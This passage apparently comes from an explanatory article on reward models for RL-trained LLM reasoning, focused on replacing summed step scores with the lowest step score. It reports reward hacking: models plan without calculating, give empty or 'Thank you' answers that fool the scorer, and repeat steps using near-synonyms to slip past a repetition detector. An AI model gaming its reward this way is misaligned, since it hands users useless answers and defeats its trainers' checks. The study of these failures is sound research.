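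The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) lists Clip and Delta among ways to stop models from exploiting step scores by repeating themselves or writing at excessive length. It also describes methods that correct a score using the average of nearby rewards, and methods that train a separate model to estimate the bias toward length and subtract a penalty for it.

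### Counting only the worst step

Adding up step scores can also encourage a model to stop too early. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) used a scoring model trained on steps that people had marked for correctness. It gave negative scores to wrong steps, so writing more steps did not always raise the total. The language model being trained learned to describe how it would solve a problem without doing the calculation.

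For example, in one solution from training, the first three steps set out the approach and the other six carried it out with some mistakes.

| Step | Score | Sum from this step on | Value under the new rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.97 | 2.54 | −0.70 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 1.57 | −0.70 |
| 3 | 0.99 | 0.82 | −0.70 |
| 4 | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.70 |
| 5 | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.70 |
| 6 | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.70 |
| 7 | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.70 |
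| 8 | −0.22 | −0.54 | 0 |
| 9 | −0.32 | −0.32 | 0 |

With summed scores, training makes the three planning steps more likely and all six solution steps less likely, including the fourth and sixth, which scored well. If the model had stopped after the planning steps, it would have earned 2.71 instead of 2.54.

Cheng and colleagues replace the sum with the lowest score in the solution. Every step up to and including the worst one receives that lowest score, and later steps receive 0. The last column of the table shows this rule. In practice, the researchers approximate it by giving low scores much more weight than high ones. Under the exact rule, repeating a good step leaves the lowest score unchanged, so the model gains nothing from the repetition.

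The test model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, averaged 39.5% on five sets of mathematics problems before this training. With summed scores, training collapsed after 25 updates, and the average had dropped to about 30% by update 80. When training used the lowest step score instead of the sum, the five results average 48.3% (the paper gives 49.3%), the same as with rewards for correct answers alone. On one of the test sets, using the lowest score took about 30% as many updates as those rewards to reach the same accuracy.

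Combining the lowest score with a check of the final answer on a tenth of the problems raised the average to 53.3%. About nine-tenths of that improvement came from one test set, AMC23, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

The new rule has the opposite weakness to the sum. Extra steps can never raise the lowest score and may reduce it, so a very short response is safest. In every run that relied only on the scoring model, the language model eventually gave empty answers or irrelevant ones such as "Thank you." The scoring model gave these responses high scores because it reads from left to right and has no information about whether more text will follow. Checking some of the final answers prevented this behavior.

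Repetition still appeared in one run that used both the lowest score and answer checks, with the step scores doubled. Until update 360, no response that passed the check was highly repetitive. At update 361, a few long, repetitive responses passed because their final answers were correct, and by update 365 training had collapsed. The researchers tried giving such responses no reward for correctness, but the model began to repeat itself with near-synonyms that their repetition detector missed.

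The repetition spread because the answer check rewarded whole responses that happened to contain it. Gao and colleagues found a different cause. Here, the lowest score gave the model no reward for repeating good steps, so there was no positive loop to remove.
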